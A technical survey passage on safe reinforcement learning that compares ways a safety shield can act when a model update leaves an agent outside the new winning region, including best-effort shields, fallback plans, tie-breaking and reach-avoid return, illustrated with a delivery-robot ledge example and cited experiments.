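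The relevant risk depends on how the system carries out the fallback. If the agent may take any action the old shield allows, the relevant risk is $F$. With a nonzero threshold, $F$ can be far above $p$ even in the old model, because the risks of separately permitted actions accumulate. $F$ should therefore cover only the remaining steps of the episode, since over an unlimited future the worst allowed policy may make a violation almost certain. A better arrangement is for the agent to stop pursuing reward and follow the old safest policy, because the four premises bound only that policy's risk. If the shield was built for certain safety, the agent can continue its task, since every allowed action preserves the proof.

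### Why the agent should not mix the two shields

Allowing any action that either shield allows can be unsafe, even if each shield is safe by itself.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with two positions, left and right, and an exit at each end. Both exits lead to safe ground. The robot cannot stand still, every move carries a 2% chance of a fall, and the threshold is 5%. The old data cover only the left exit, so in the worst old model the right exit is a fatal drop. The new model uses only recent data, which cover only the right exit, so the left exit may be fatal in that model.

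The old shield allows only moves to the left, which get the robot out in one move from the left position, with a 2% risk of falling, and in two moves from the right position, with a 4% risk. It blocks moving right from the left position because going right and then coming back would take three moves and carry a 5.9% risk. The new shield is the mirror image and allows only moves to the right. Following either shield alone, the robot gets out with a risk of at most 4%. But if it may follow either shield at each move, it can move right from the left position, as the new shield allows, then left from the right position, as the old one allows. If it keeps going back and forth like this, it has probably fallen after 35 moves.

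The corridor example depends on two models that disagree, but mixing shields can also fail with a single, correct model. In the two-room example, a shield may safely permit the fatal action in one room but not in both. If one shield permits it in the first room and another in the second, allowing every action that either shield permits raises the risk from one half to one. Heck and colleagues avoid this by adding permissions one at a time, recomputing the risk of the worst allowed policy after each, and rejecting any permission that pushes the risk past the threshold.

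Shields that guarantee safety with certainty are an exception. If both models are correct about which transitions are possible, every action allowed by either shield leads to a state in one of the two winning regions, where at least one shield again allows an action. Mixing the shields is then safe, but it depends on both models being right, whereas obeying the old shield throughout requires only the old model to be right.

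### Reusing the last certified plan

Control engineers use the same kind of fallback in model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of inputs, applies the first one, and plans again from the state it reaches. In the safe versions, a plan is certified if it respects the constraints under every model consistent with the data and ends in a terminal set, a region where a known backup controller keeps the system safe. If the controller cannot find a certified plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the last certified plan.

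Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) prove by induction in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* that a controller that falls back on its previous plan always has a plan leading to the terminal set, where the backup controller can keep the system safe. The system starts in that set. At each later step, if the controller finds a new certified plan, that plan leads to the terminal set. If it finds none, it drops the input it has already applied, moves the others forward and adds the backup controller at the end, and this shifted plan also leads to the terminal set. The proof of the second case doesn't rely on the new planning problem, just as the argument for keeping the old shield doesn't rely on the new model.

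The extended version of *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) updates the model after every step, so the controller may be following a plan that it certified several models ago. The safety theorem still holds because it assumes that, with probability greater than $1-\delta$, the confidence intervals of all the successive models are correct at once, which means that any two of the model sets share the true model. The theorem therefore covers the case where the new model can no longer prove the old plan safe, but its assumption excludes the case where new data contradict the old model. The paper also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and fixed, that the unknown part of them is smooth, and that the backup controller is safe in the real system, not only in the learned model.

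Their earlier experiments did not fully meet the assumption about the intervals. In an inverted pendulum simulation, they used two standard deviations because they thought the theoretical width might be too conservative. The simulation shows that the method can explore usefully, but the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Results were best when the controller planned four steps ahead.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use the same mechanism in a predictive safety filter, which is very close to a shield. The filter takes the input that a learning program proposes and looks for a certified plan that begins with that input, or with one as close to it as possible. If no plan of the full length $N$ exists, the filter looks for one of length $N-1$, which it can find because the tail of the previous plan is a solution. It keeps shortening the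 plan until the system reaches the terminal set, where the backup controller takes over. The guarantee requires a bound on the model's error that holds with the desired probability at all times jointly, not just at each time separately.

In Wabersich and Zeilinger's simulation, a program learned within eight episodes to swing a pendulum upright while staying within limits that allowed only five degrees of overshoot. They updated the model after each 70-step episode, so the simulation did not test whether a plan still works when the model is updated partway through an episode. Their proof does not settle this either, because it compares successive plans made with the same central estimate of the model.

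Dey and Bhasin (2026) address that case in *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes*. Their controller keeps a set that contains the system's unknown parameters, and a point estimate that it uses to predict the system's motion. Each update removes from the set the values that new measurements rule out. If the point estimate stays the same, a smaller set can only loosen the planning constraints, so a feasible plan remains feasible. A new point estimate, however, changes the prediction model, and the planning problem may then have no solution even though the uncertainty has decreased. When this happens, the controller returns to the previous estimate and the control settings computed for it, and enlarges the set just enough to include that estimate again. Dey and Bhasin prove that if the planning problem has a solution at one step, it has one at every later step.

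The restored estimate may be one that the measurements have already ruled out. This does no harm, because safety in Dey and Bhasin's scheme depends on the set containing the true parameters, not on the estimate being right. The ledge in variant B is worse because the evidence there counts against the old set itself. Dey and Bhasin avoid this conflict through the strong assumptions that the initial set contains the true parameters, disturbances never exceed a known bound, and the parameters never change. The intersection can then never be empty. An interval learned from samples of a random process is not certain to contain the true value.

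Other controllers use similar fallbacks. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) uses the backup controller from the previous step whenever the test of a new input fails. *Deep learning adaptive Model Predictive Control of Fed-Batch Cultivations* (2025) plans bioreactor control around a reference trajectory that it keeps updating. If an update makes the planning problem infeasible, the controller returns to the previous trajectory, shifted by one step. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that recalibrating the model at each step may break the guarantee that later plans will exist, but cannot make a step already taken unsafe.

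Another option is to base the fallback on a model that is not learned. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues) uses a fixed backup policy and a known, deterministic model. Before each action, the shield simulates whether the backup policy could still bring the agent to a safe resting state within a set number of steps, and it overrides the action if not. Since the backup policy leads from one recoverable state to another, the agent always has a way out. However, a fixed backup policy ignores the task, and may stop the agent in front of an obstacle that it could have driven around. To reduce this problem, the shield plans recovery actions that also make progress on the task. On 13 benchmarks, it intervened 76% less often than the ordinary version, and the agent's returns were 29% higher.

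Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, separate the models in a similar way. A fixed model of the possible transitions determines which actions are safe, and a learned model is used only to choose among them, so errors in the learned model can reduce reward but not safety, and no update can invalidate a safety proof. However, designers must know the safety-relevant transitions beforehand, and the problem of the shrinking region arises when they don't.

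A certified plan has an advantage over an old shield because its length is fixed. The controller depends on the old model for a known number of steps and then reaches a terminal set whose safety does not depend on the learned model. An old shield may have no such end point, so the agent could rely on outdated estimates for the rest of a long episode. Designers can get the same benefit by storing with each shield a place whose safety does not depend on the estimates, such as the delivery robot's dock, and the safest route to it from every state in the region.

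Even then, the route's safety depends on the accuracy of the model that certified it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a predictive safety filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original filter works.

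## Choosing the action with the lowest probability of violation

An old shield is worth keeping only while there is reason to believe the model behind it. After that, the agent can adopt the new model immediately, even though that model gives no guarantee at the required threshold, and take the action with the lowest probability of violation. A best-effort shield enforces this choice.

To rank the actions, the shield needs the probability of violation for each action $a$ in state $s$, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards:

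$$Q(s,a) = \operatorname*{opt}_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \min_{a} Q(s,a),$$

where $V$ equals 1 in forbidden states. This is the Bellman equation for the minimum probability of violation, and it has three forms. If "opt" is a maximum, $Q$ is the worst case over the confidence set and $V$ is the robust value. If "opt" is a minimum, $Q$ is the best case. If the designer replaces the confidence set with a single estimated distribution, there is nothing to optimise over and $Q$ is a point estimate. The strictest best-effort shield allows only the actions for which $Q(s,a)$ equals $V(s)$. For a shield that demands certain safety in a known model, this comes to the same thing as maximising the chance of getting back into the winning region.

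To compare the three forms on the ledge, let the new intervals for "across" and "detour" be [0.04, 0.07] and [0.02, 0.06], and take the midpoints as point estimates:

| Manoeuvre | Best case | Point estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back, variant A | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| Back, variant B | 0.03 | 0.055 | 0.08 |
| Across | 0.04 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
| Detour | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A shield that ranks by worst case chooses the detour at 0.06, and so does one that ranks by point estimate. Going back ranks higher only by the best case in variant A.

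If the true model is in the new confidence set and the robot completes the detour, it falls with probability at most 0.06. This is still a guarantee, though a weaker one than the designers wanted. The other two columns don't give such a bound.

The detour's worst case under the old model was also low, at 0.04. Its risk is therefore at most 0.06 whichever of the two models is right, compared with 0.08 for going back and 0.07 for going across. Engineers can look for such actions in a larger model by giving each transition the smallest interval that covers both its old and new intervals, then computing worst cases from these wider intervals. The resulting bound holds if either confidence set contains the true model.

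### How much slack to allow

A shield that allows only the safest action leaves the agent no freedom to pursue its task, so designers usually add some tolerance. An absolute tolerance allows every action with $Q(s,a) \le p$, as the ordinary shield does, but outside the winning region no action meets this condition.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, considered an even stricter absolute rule, which assumes that the agent will make the worst possible decisions after the current one. This rule would bound the risk whatever the agent did later, but it might allow no action in some states. They chose a relative tolerance instead. Their δ-shield allows an action if $\delta \cdot Q(s,a) \le V(s)$, the same rule that Könighofer and colleagues later used for agents in corridors. With $\delta$ at 1 it allows only the safest actions,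 and at 0 it allows every action. The shield does not change the lowest achievable risk in any state.

An additive tolerance allows every action with $Q(s,a) \le V(s) + \kappa$. Heck and colleagues include both relative and additive tolerances in their experiments. On the ledge, a relative tolerance with $\delta = 0.8$ and an additive one with $\kappa = 0.01$ both allow the detour and "across" and block "back". They differ when the risks are much smaller or larger. If the safest action has a risk of 0.001, the relative rule allows risks up to 0.00125 and the additive rule up to 0.011. If it has a risk of 0.6, the relative rule allows up to 0.75 and the additive rule only up to 0.61. A best-effort shield takes over when the risks are already high, which is where the relative rule is loosest, so an additive tolerance suits it better.

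The agent can use up the tolerance again at every step, so a $\kappa$ of 0.01 could add as much as 0.05 to the risk over the five steps of the detour. In general, these local rules give no guarantee for a whole episode. Jansen and colleagues point out that designers can change $\delta$ while the agent is running, with no new computation, and they use this to loosen the shield when the agent stops making progress. After a shield switch, it makes sense to tighten the shield instead, by setting the tolerance to zero until the agent is back in the winning region.

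Jansen and colleagues tested δ-shields on the arcade game Pac-Man, looking ten steps ahead. During 300 training episodes on a small maze with one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% of games and the unshielded agent won 4%. With two ghosts on a larger maze, they won 40% and 4%, and with three ghosts, 7% and 1%. On the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither agent won a game. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player, after which even the least dangerous move was a bad one.

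### A test of the fallback rule

Brorholt and colleagues tested a best-effort rule with a learned model. Their shield allows exactly the actions that can keep the agent safe for the next $h$ steps with probability at least $1-\theta$. If there are none, it allows every action whose probability of staying safe is within $\kappa$ of the highest available. By default $\theta$ is 0.05, $\kappa$ is 0.01 and $h$ is 100. The construction comes from Galesloot and colleagues, who applied it to a fixed dataset.

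Under the new model, no manoeuvre on the ledge is at least 95% safe, so the fallback applies. The shield then allows both the detour, which is 94% safe, and "across", which is 93% safe. The robot may therefore go across, although that manoeuvre does not meet the threshold under either the old model or the new one.

Brorholt and colleagues compared 21 configurations of their method, running each one 100 times, in five environments with 202 to 2,000 states. Two of the environments are the aircraft problem and the choice between two roads. In the other three, an ant has to get around a predator without slipping towards it, an agent looks for rewards among sinkholes, and another agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well.

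Before the first update, the shields that ranked actions by worst case or point estimate mostly used the fallback, while the optimistic shields classified almost everything as safe and rarely used it. After one or two updates, most decisions in four of the five environments used the ordinary threshold, except sometimes under the robust shield with Hoeffding intervals.

The fallback stayed in use in the aircraft environment because learning the other plane's random behaviour takes more data than learning where fixed obstacles are. The final policies violated the safety property in 8.3% of episodes, although $\theta$ was 5%. They also earned slightly more reward than policies trained under a shield that knew the true probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the agent's frequent visits to profitable states, which narrow the intervals there and make those states look safer than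 ones it has hardly explored.

Ranking actions by their worst-case probability of violation penalises those with little data. Suppose one action has failed 100 times in 1,000 trials and another has never failed in 20. With an error probability of 0.05 for each interval, their worst-case failure probabilities are 0.143 and 0.304, so the shield chooses the first action, which fails about one time in ten. If the second action also failed 10% of the time, it would get through 20 trials without a failure only 12% of the time, so the evidence slightly favours it. Preferring the known risk is defensible in a single emergency, but an agent that does so throughout a long training run never collects more data on the alternative. Brorholt and colleagues saw this in the aircraft environment, where robust shields did not always lead to safer policies than optimistic ones.

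They also varied the number of episodes between updates, which is 1,000 by default. The table gives the share of episodes in which the final policy was unsafe, with its mean reward in brackets:

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Ant | Sinkholes | Two roads | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% (14.94) | 9.7% (−10.74) | 5.4% (78.71) | 0.0% (5.12) | 0.0% (−2.32) |
| 500 | 10.5% (14.99) | 11.0% (−10.46) | 4.1% (84.78) | 0.0% (5.12) | 1.9% (2.95) |
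| 1,000 | 8.3% (14.89) | 4.5% (5.27) | 3.6% (57.05) | 0.0% (5.12) | 3.9% (8.27) |
| 1,500 | 7.8% (14.81) | 3.7% (6.17) | 3.6% (54.40) | 0.0% (5.12) | 3.5% (11.02) |
| 2,000 | 7.0% (14.72) | 4.0% (6.06) | 3.6% (57.93) | 0.0% (5.12) | 8.2% (12.92) |

Updating less often made the final policies safer in the aircraft, ant and sinkhole environments. In the gravity well environment it made them less safe but increased their reward, and in the two road environments it made no difference. So no update interval is best in general, and updating more often is not always safer.

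All these updates came between episodes, so the results test the fallback rule but not a shield switch in the middle of an episode. Agents needed the fallback because of bad luck, a random unshielded move or a model that was still too coarse, not because an update had invalidated their safety proof partway through an episode.

### When every action looks fatal

If the worst case for every action is certain violation, the fallback rule gives them all a value of 1. They then tie for safest, so the shield allows every action, including any known to be fatal.

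Such ties arise easily. A transition with no data has an interval that runs from almost 0 to 1. Combining two models can also cause a tie, as in the corridor example, where intervals wide enough to cover both models make both exits potentially fatal. A long horizon has a similar effect. Jansen and colleagues note that the probability of a violation over an unlimited future is often one, which is a reason they look only a fixed number of steps ahead.

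The tolerance can treat actions as tied even when their values differ. Suppose a model has 5,000 uncertain transitions and its intervals must all hold at once with probability 0.9. An action with 100 trials and no failures then still has a worst-case failure probability of about 0.24. If the agent needs 20 such steps to finish its task, the worst-case probability of a violation is 0.996. An action that causes a violation immediately has a value of 1. The difference is smaller than Brorholt and colleagues' default tolerance of 0.01, so that action would be allowed too.

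*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes breaking ties between policies with the same worst case by comparing them under the other models in the set. It calls a policy best-effort only if no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. This is stricter than allowing any action that is safest in the worst case. For example, suppose one action reaches a rewarding state with an unknown probability $\xi$ between 0 and 0.5, and another reaches it with probability $2\xi$. The two actions tie in the worst case, where $\xi$ is zero, but the second is better for every other value, so a best-effort policy always takes it.

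Their algorithm finds the policies with the best worst case and then, among those, the ones with the best best case. If several are left, it compares how quickly their values improve as the model moves away from the worst case. Without a way to break ties, the choice can depend on the order in which the program lists the actions. On simulated slippery grids, the model checker PRISM chose the better of two tied actions in about 22% of states when the program listed that action second, and in 85% to 90% when it listed that action first. A second pass for the best case raised this to 100% and less than doubled the computing time. These experiments minimised travel time, but the same procedure should work for probabilities of violation.

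A best-case tie-break tends to favor actions the agent has no data on. Suppose two actions tie because both may lead to unexplored places. One of them caused an immediate violation in 15 of 50 trials, and the agent has never tried the other. The tie-break chooses the untried action because its best-case probability of violation is close to zero. A point estimate can be more cautious. When each action has two possible outcomes, the point estimator in Brorholt and colleagues' experiments starts by treating them as equally likely, so it puts the risk of immediate violation at 35% for the tried action and 50% for the untried one. This caution was a handicap during training in the ant environment, where agents with this estimator hardly left the area around the start, but an agent in an emergency has little reason to explore.

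If every action's worst-case probability of violation reaches 1 over 100 steps, the probabilities may still differ over five, so the shield can shorten the horizon until they do. In the example with 5,000 transitions, a one-step horizon is enough to separate the fatal action, which still has a value of 1, from the careful one, which has 0.24. Delaying a violation is useful if something may change in the meantime, such as a new update or the arrival of a human operator. If nothing will change, delay can be a mistake, because the action that postpones a violation longest may make it certain in the end, while one that is riskier in the short term might avoid it.

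The shield can reasonably start by discarding any action that makes a violation certain even in the best case, as long as some other action does not. It can then compare the remaining actions by their probability of violation over a short horizon if help or new data may arrive in time, and by point estimates of the violation probability if not.

### Ranking by distance

Ties are rare if the shield ranks actions by a physical margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) ranks actions this way for simulated robots whose gravity, mass, friction and other parameters vary between episodes. A program re-estimates the robot's dynamics from the latest observed transitions, so the shield's model changes during an episode, unlike the one in Brorholt and colleagues'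 experiments.

When the robot comes close to danger, the shield samples candidate actions from the agent's policy and predicts the next state for each. It scores each action's safety as the predicted margin minus an allowance for prediction error. If any candidates have positive scores, the shield picks at random among those with the highest scores. Otherwise, it executes the sampled action with the highest score. In the version that looks one step ahead, the allowance is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. When no score is positive, this version therefore picks the sampled action with the largest predicted margin, which makes it a best-effort shield based on point estimates.

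The fallback affects the proof as well. Kwon and colleagues show that, in the long run, the average rate of violations per step is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds its allowance. The term $\bar\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1, and it is zero only if a safe action exists at every step. With $\delta$ at 2%, as in their experiments, an $\bar\epsilon$ of 0.1 gives a bound of 11.8%, and an $\bar\epsilon$ of 1 gives no bound at all. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing $\bar\epsilon = 0$ would take complete knowledge of the dynamics.

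In the tests, the robots got close enough to danger to trigger the shield between 7% and 29% of the time, depending on the robot and the task. The full method combined the shield with a training objective that discouraged risky behaviour. With extra obstacles and parameters outside the training range, it achieved high reward with few violations, and the shield on its own did somewhat less well. For an agent already outside the winning region, the shield's main limitations are that it considers only actions the policy proposes and usually looks just one or two steps ahead. The action with the largest safety margin at the next step may therefore lead to a state with no safe way forward.

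### Opponents instead of probabilities

Shields designed to guarantee safety with certainty model the environment as an opponent, so they have no probabilities to compare. From any state outside the winning region, the opponent can force a violation whatever the agent does. Classical methods therefore rank all actions and strategies from such a state equally.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a synthesis tool optimises only for correctness, the system it builds may stop serving all planes when the 101st arrives, because the assumption no longer holds. One of the paper's four goals for such systems, "Never Give Up", is that a system that cannot guarantee success should still try to succeed where the environment allows it.

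*Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (Faella, 2008) formalizes this idea. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every behaviour of the opponent and better against at least one. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Faella proves that a strategy is admissible exactly when it wins whenever the opponent can no longer prevent a win, and keeps a win possible whenever one is still possible with the opponent's help.

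For many goals, such a strategy is simple to compute. In states where the agent can force a win, it plays its winning strategy. In other states, it plays a strategy that would win if the opponent cooperated. The method requires a goal that does not depend on how a run begins. A safety property meets this requirement if designers make every forbidden state a trap, so that avoiding violations means not ending up in a trap.

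When the delivery robot is on the ledge, both actions may end in a violation, but only "back" might avoid one, so an admissible strategy goes back. A shield that treated all actions from a losing state as equal would let the robot walk into the pit.

On the ramp, admissibility does not help the robot choose. Going back can take it to the hall, where it is safe. Going forward takes it to the ledge, where it can survive if it never slips into the pit. Each strategy keeps the robot safe against some opponent behaviours that would defeat the other, so neither dominates. But with the toy model's slip probabilities, the risk of a violation is 2.2% for going back and 21.7% for going forward.

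When the probabilities are unknown, Faella also considers assuming that the opponent chooses at random, with every possible outcome equally likely. On the ramp, this gives a risk of one third for going back and two thirds for going forward, which correctly ranks going back as safer, although the numbers are far from the true ones. Faella regards this as a strong assumption about the opponent. Bloem and colleagues add that a strategy that is optimal against a random opponent may lose to a hostile one in a state where the agent could have forced a win. They see a use for the random model in losing states, where the agent cannot force a win anyway.

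Another approach is to ask a person for help. Some controllers track whether the environment is behaving in a way that would make them fail, and alert a human operator a set number of steps before a failure could occur. These controllers raise no alarm while the environment is harmless, even if no strategy could guarantee safety in the worst case. Asking for help is an option for cars and aircraft with somebody on board, but for a robot on a ledge only if an operator can take over within a few steps.

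### Proving a weaker property

Designers can look for a weaker property that can still be guaranteed from the current state under the new model, instead of keeping the safety property and accepting a higher risk of violating it. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* automates this. When the environment breaks one of the shield's assumptions, the method pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they are consistent with what happened. It then checks whether the system can still keep all the guarantees in its specification, and weakens the guarantees only if it can't. The method changes the specification until the new winning region contains the current state.

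The paper's simpler test uses a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because sparks could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the guarantees conflict, and the repaired specification requires pumping only when there is no methane. In ten repetitions, agents with the adaptive shield always met the repaired specification, while agents with a fixed shield built on the original guarantees always failed once the assumption broke. The adaptive shield also earned a higher reward than a fixed controller built from the repaired specification (−765 versus −1,018).

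In the second test, the video game Seaquest, a submarine's oxygen starts to run out twice as fast as the specification assumes. The repair keeps the guarantee that the oxygen never runs out but gives up some of the requirements to reach divers. Again, the adaptive shield succeeded every time and the fixed shields failed. Success in both tests means meeting the repaired guarantees, so a shield can succeed every time even after giving up part of the original ones. That is easy to accept in Seaquest, but giving up the guarantee against falling off a ledge would be harder to accept.

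This method can also be slow for large specifications, because each repair alternates between a program that proposes a weaker specification and one that checks it. A submarine in a game can wait for the repair to finish, but the walking robot cannot stand still on the ledge, so its designers would have to prepare a ranked list of weaker properties in advance and compute a shield for each.

When the property sets a probability threshold, the simplest way to weaken it is to raise the threshold. If the designers raise $p$ from 0.05 to 0.06, the ledge is back in the winning region and the shield allows only the detour. A best-effort shield with no tolerance also allows only the detour, so it in effect raises its own threshold to $V(s)$. Stating the new threshold explicitly at least records how much safety the switch gives up, and lets the designers set a limit above which the robot must call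 for help.

A property can also be weakened by requiring it to hold for only a limited number of steps. When safety must be certain, the rounds of deletion already show how many safe steps the agent can guarantee from each state outside the winning region. One step, as on the delivery robot's ramp, is too few for most purposes, but a guarantee of 50 steps could keep the agent provably safe long enough to receive another update.

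## Steering the agent back into the new winning region

A best-effort shield ranks actions only by risk and does not direct the agent toward any particular states. Designers can also require the agent to return to the new winning region $W_{\text{new}}$ without a violation on the way, since the new shield's proof applies again there. This is a reach-avoid problem, in which the agent must reach one set of states while avoiding another.

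### Maximising the chance of return

Let $R(s)$ be the highest probability, over all policies, of entering $W_{\text{new}}$ from state $s$ before any violation. It equals 1 in $W_{\text{new}}$ and 0 in forbidden states, and elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

$$R(s) = \max_{a}\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s').$$

Value iteration computes it. Start with $R_0$ equal to 1 in $W_{\text{new}}$ and 0 everywhere else, and in each round apply the right-hand side to the states that are neither in the region nor forbidden:

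$$R_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a}\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_k(s').$$

After $k$ rounds, $R_k(s)$ is the highest probability of returning to the new winning region from $s$ within $k$ steps. These values never decrease as $k$ grows, and converge to $R(s)$. The agent takes a maximising action at each step, and the new shield takes over as soon as the agent enters the region.

Suppose the delivery robot's new shield demands certain safety, so that its region is the dock and the hall:

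| Rounds | Ramp | Ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.720 |
| 5 | 0.978 | 0.778 |
| Limit | 0.978 | 0.783 |

The minimum violation probabilities for the same states were 2.2% and 21.7%. Each pair adds up to 100%.

### When return and safety are the same goal

In a finite model with known probabilities and an unlimited horizon, the lowest probability of violation from any state $s$ is $V(s) = 1 - R(s)$, where $R(s)$ is the highest probability of returning to $W$, the region where the agent can stay safe with certainty.

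The proof depends on the fact that, with probability 1, a run cannot stay outside $W$ forever without a violation. Each state outside $W$ gets the number of the round that deleted it, and forbidden states get the number 0. Round $k$ deletes a state because each of its actions has a possible successor that is forbidden or was deleted earlier. Whatever the agent does there, the next state has a lower number with probability at least $q$, the smallest positive transition probability in the model. If this happens at every step, the run reaches a forbidden state within $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of rounds. So from any state outside $W$, under any policy, the chance of a violation within $n$ steps is at least $q^n$. The chance that a run has neither entered $W$ nor violated the property after $mn$ steps is at most $(1-q^n)^m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows.

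Under any policy, a run ends in a violation unless it enters $W$ first, so the probability of violation is at least $1 - R(s)$. An agent can achieve this lower bound by following the best return policy until it enters $W$ and then taking only actions that the shield allows, since these never lead to a violation.

The same equality holds for each action, so the reach-avoid rule and a best-effort shield with no tolerance allow the same actions. Designers who need guaranteed safety in a known model can therefore use whichever is easier to compute.

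The proof extends to an interval model if every possible transition has a lower bound above zero. Otherwise the two goals can differ, because they can have different worst cases. Suppose a robot is waiting at a door that opens at each step with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.5. Crossing the wet sill behind the door carries a 10% chance of a fall and a 90% chance of reaching safe ground. The risk of a fall is highest, at 10%, if the door eventually opens. The probability of return is lowest, at zero, if the door never opens, although the robot then never falls.

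### Finite horizons and threshold regions

With a finite horizon, a run can end with the agent still outside the region but unharmed. In two steps from the ramp, the delivery robot gets back to the region with probability 0.90, falls into the pit with probability 0.02, and is on the ramp again with probability 0.08. That last outcome is a failure under a reach-avoid rule but a success under a rule that minimises violation.

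This can change the choice of action. Suppose the walking robot can also cling to its narrow ledge, with a 1% chance of falling at each step. If it clings indefinitely, it will eventually fall. Over three steps, though, the risk of clinging is about 3%, compared with 7% for going across and about 3.6% for the first three steps of the detour, if the detour's risk is spread evenly. A shield that minimises the risk of violation over three steps would let the robot cling, and if it kept recomputing with the same horizon, the robot would cling until it fell. A reach-avoid rule with the same horizon doesn't count clinging as a success, but it also rejects the five-step detour and sends the robot across. The horizon has to be at least as long as the slowest route worth considering.

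When a threshold defines the region, the manoeuvre most likely to reach it may not have the lowest total risk, because the agent still runs some risk after entering. For example, the robot on the ledge could have a fourth manoeuvre, climbing to a shelf. It falls on the way with probability 0.04, and getting from the shelf to safe ground carries a further risk of 0.05. The shelf just meets the 5% threshold, so it belongs to the new region. Climbing returns the robot to the region with probability 0.96 and the detour with probability 0.94, so the reach-avoid rule selects climbing. But the total risk of climbing is $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.05 = 0.088$, compared with 0.06 for the detour.

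The loss from aiming at the wrong target is limited. In a known model with an unlimited horizon,

$$1 - R(s) \;\le\; V(s) \;\le\; 1 - R(s) + p\,R(s),$$

where $R$ now refers to the threshold region. An agent that returns with the best probability and then follows the safest policy exceeds the minimum risk by at most $p$. If it instead resumes its task on arrival, this bound no longer applies, because the risks of separately permitted actions accumulate. Designers can remove the discrepancy altogether by crediting each entry state with $1 - V(s')$ instead of 1, which turns the reach-avoid problem back into the problem of minimising violation.

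### The fastest way back

Another goal could be to return as quickly as possible. On the ledge, this means going across (one step, risk 0.07) instead of taking the detour (five steps, risk 0.06).

Speed needs a careful definition. The expected time to return is infinite for all three original manoeuvres, because each may end in a fall and a fallen robot never returns. If the designers counted time only until the run ends, a quick fall would score well. A discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 avoids both problems:

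$$R_\gamma(s) = \gamma\,\max_{a}\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_\gamma(s').$$

Discounting by $\gamma$ is the same as assuming that every step carries an extra chance $1-\gamma$ of disaster that is missing from the model. With $\gamma = 0.998$, the detour scores 0.931 and going across scores 0.928. With $\gamma = 0.997$, the detour scores 0.926 and going across scores 0.927. Going across scores higher once the extra risk exceeds about 0.27% per step.

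Time outside the region matters in itself when each step carries an unmeasured risk, such as gusts of wind that the data do not cover. The agent has some reason to suspect such a risk, since the update has just shown that its model was less reliable than the designers thought. But this is a reason to hurry only if the risk grows with exposure. If the risk comes from trying an unfamiliar movement, a single jump back into the region may be worse than five ordinary steps. Time also matters if harm builds up, as with heat or radiation, and because the next shield update is more likely to interrupt a longer route.

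For limits that are not fatal to cross, Doyen and Saint-Pierre (1997), in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*, proposed a measure called the time of crisis. Given a set $K$ of acceptable states, this is the least total time that a trajectory from the current state can spend outside $K$. They proved that computing it amounts to solving an ordinary problem of staying within constraints, in a space with one more dimension. Designers can do something similar with a shield on a finite model. They attach to each state a counter of the steps the system may still spend outside its limits, forbid the counter to drop below zero, and apply the deletion procedure to the state-counter pairs. The smallest counter value with which a state remains after deletion is its time of crisis against the worst environment.

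The fastest route back to the winning region does not always minimise the time spent in crisis, because a slower route can pass through acceptable states on the way. *About the minimal time crisis problem in the prey-predator Lotka-Volterra model* treats an ecosystem as in crisis when prey density falls below a threshold, with predator mortality as the control. The states from which the density can stay above the threshold forever correspond to the winning region for certain safety, and they form a smaller set than the acceptable states. *Viability analysis and minimal time problems for the Lotka-Volterra prey-predator model* reports that, from a large set of starting points, the control that minimises time in crisis spends less time below the threshold than the control that reaches this smaller set fastest.

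If $K$ is itself a region of certain safety and the model is deterministic, the two goals coincide, because a system that has entered $K$ never has to leave. A threshold region does not guarantee this. The delivery robot may reach the ramp, slip back to the ledge and have to recover again. *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) defines recovery time as the first moment after which the state remains acceptable for the rest of the run, so a brief visit to the region does not count as recovery.

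### Promising a return within a fixed number of steps

If a shield requires safety with certainty, no strategy can guarantee that an agent outside the winning region will return to it without a violation, however many steps it takes. If the agent could force such a return whatever the environment did, it could then stay safe forever, so its current state would already be in the region.

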